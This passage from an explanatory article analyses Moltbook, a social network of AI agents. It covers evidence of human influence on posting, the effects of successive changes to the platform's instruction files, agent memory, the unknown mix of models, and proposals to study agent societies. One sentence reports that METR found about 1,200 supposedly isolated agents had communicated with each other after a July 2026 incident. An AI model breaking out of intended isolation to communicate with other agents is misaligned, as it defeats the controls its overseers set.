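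The percentages are less certain than they look, because automatic agents can also post irregularly. Suppose an agent posts every four hours for 40 hours, then every half hour for the next 40 because its checklist changed. The intervals between its posts have a coefficient of variation of about 1.24, so Ning Li's test would class the agent as human-influenced even though no human intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents posted or commented irregularly, often less than a minute apart, and they attribute this to automated scripts.

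Ning Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular posters made up 88 per cent of the agents active in the first six hours afterwards, which suggests that people were bringing their agents back. But Ning Li also reports an unusually high share of regular posters from 3 to 6 February, and gives a conflicting explanation for it, that automatic agents returned before people did.

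Other evidence also points to human involvement. Brach and colleagues cite earlier research in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours. In Ning Li's early data, four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments, nearly all on one day, and their timing suggested coordination. People may have started both these comments and the famous manifestos, so a simulation that modelled autonomous agents accurately could still have missed them.

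### A checklist that kept changing

The instructions were another input that a forecaster could not have fixed in advance. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after each of six changes. A January limit on comments had no visible effect. The table shows the other five changes.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened afterwards |
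|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Checks every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | The share of posts that received a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on what new agents could do in their first 24 hours | Average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the main community | Daily crypto posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before posts became visible, and looser rules on following | Daily posts rose by 160% |
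| About 1 March | A new checklist, with advice not to post merely because time had passed | Daily posts fell by 48% |

The limits on new agents had the clearest effect, since they directly restricted what those agents could do. The effect of the ban on crypto promotion is harder to judge. Crypto's share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent at first, which implies that other posts there fell by about 79 per cent over the same period. Most of the drop in crypto posts may therefore have had other causes.

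Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents obey hard limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice. The March checklist only partly supports this. Under the checklist, agents were supposed to reply first to activity on their own posts, but the share of discussions in which the post's author took part stayed at about 13 per cent. The data cover only four days after the change, so a slower effect is possible.

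A forecaster in January could have made separate projections for different instructions, as the Imperial team did for different lockdown policies. A single forecast would also have had to predict the changes Moltbook's operators would make, some of which were probably responses to what the agents had done.

### Memory, models and connections

Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook agents have memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no lasting memory between sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the features that distinguish Moltbook from earlier agent societies. Both may be right about some agents, because owners set up their agents differently. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) adds that an agent can rewrite its own SOUL.md if its owner allows it, which would carry a change into later sessions.

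Memory could decide whether agents influence one another in the long run. Suppose each session moves an agent 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards what its community rewards. An agent that keeps these changes will have covered

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

of the distance after 100 sessions, which takes about two days at one session every half hour. An agent that forgets everything between sessions will be back where it started. Li, Li and Zhou's finding that agents do not adapt may therefore describe how owners had set them up in early 2026, and might not hold for agents with better memories.

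Nobody outside the platform knows the mix of language models either. Only 1.5 per cent of agents name a model in their profile, and 89 per cent of those name Claude, but there is no reason to assume that the other agents use a similar mix. In the song experiments, some models herded several times as strongly as others, so a population dominated by a strongly herding model could produce much more lopsided popularity. An owner can also switch models, or receive an update, without any visible change to the account.

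Even the assumption about which agents can interact may be wrong. After an incident in July 2026, the independent AI evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other. A forecast that treated them as separate would have used the wrong interaction network.

### Agent societies as a subject of their own

Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should study AI agent societies in their own right, and not only as simulations of human society or as larger collections of single agents. In their view, a population of agents needs at least four properties to count as a society:

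- Each agent pursues its own objectives, or its user's, even when they conflict with those of other agents.
- Shared rules govern what agents may do and what happens when they break the rules.
- The agents make their own decisions, though people may give them general goals.
- The population is large, and its members keep interacting in ways that develop over time.

No existing system fully meets this standard. Park's simulated town was too small, and its agents had cooperative goals. Simulated markets give agents competing goals, but often have only two agents and allow them few kinds of action. Moltbook is large enough, but its public posts don't show how far the agents make their own decisions or whether they have stable goals of their own.

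Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn each property into settings they can vary, such as the range of actions open to an agent or how often the platform audits it. This would help forecasters learn which properties affect the outcome. They can't learn this from Moltbook alone, because it has only one history, in which the agents, their owners and the rules all changed at once.
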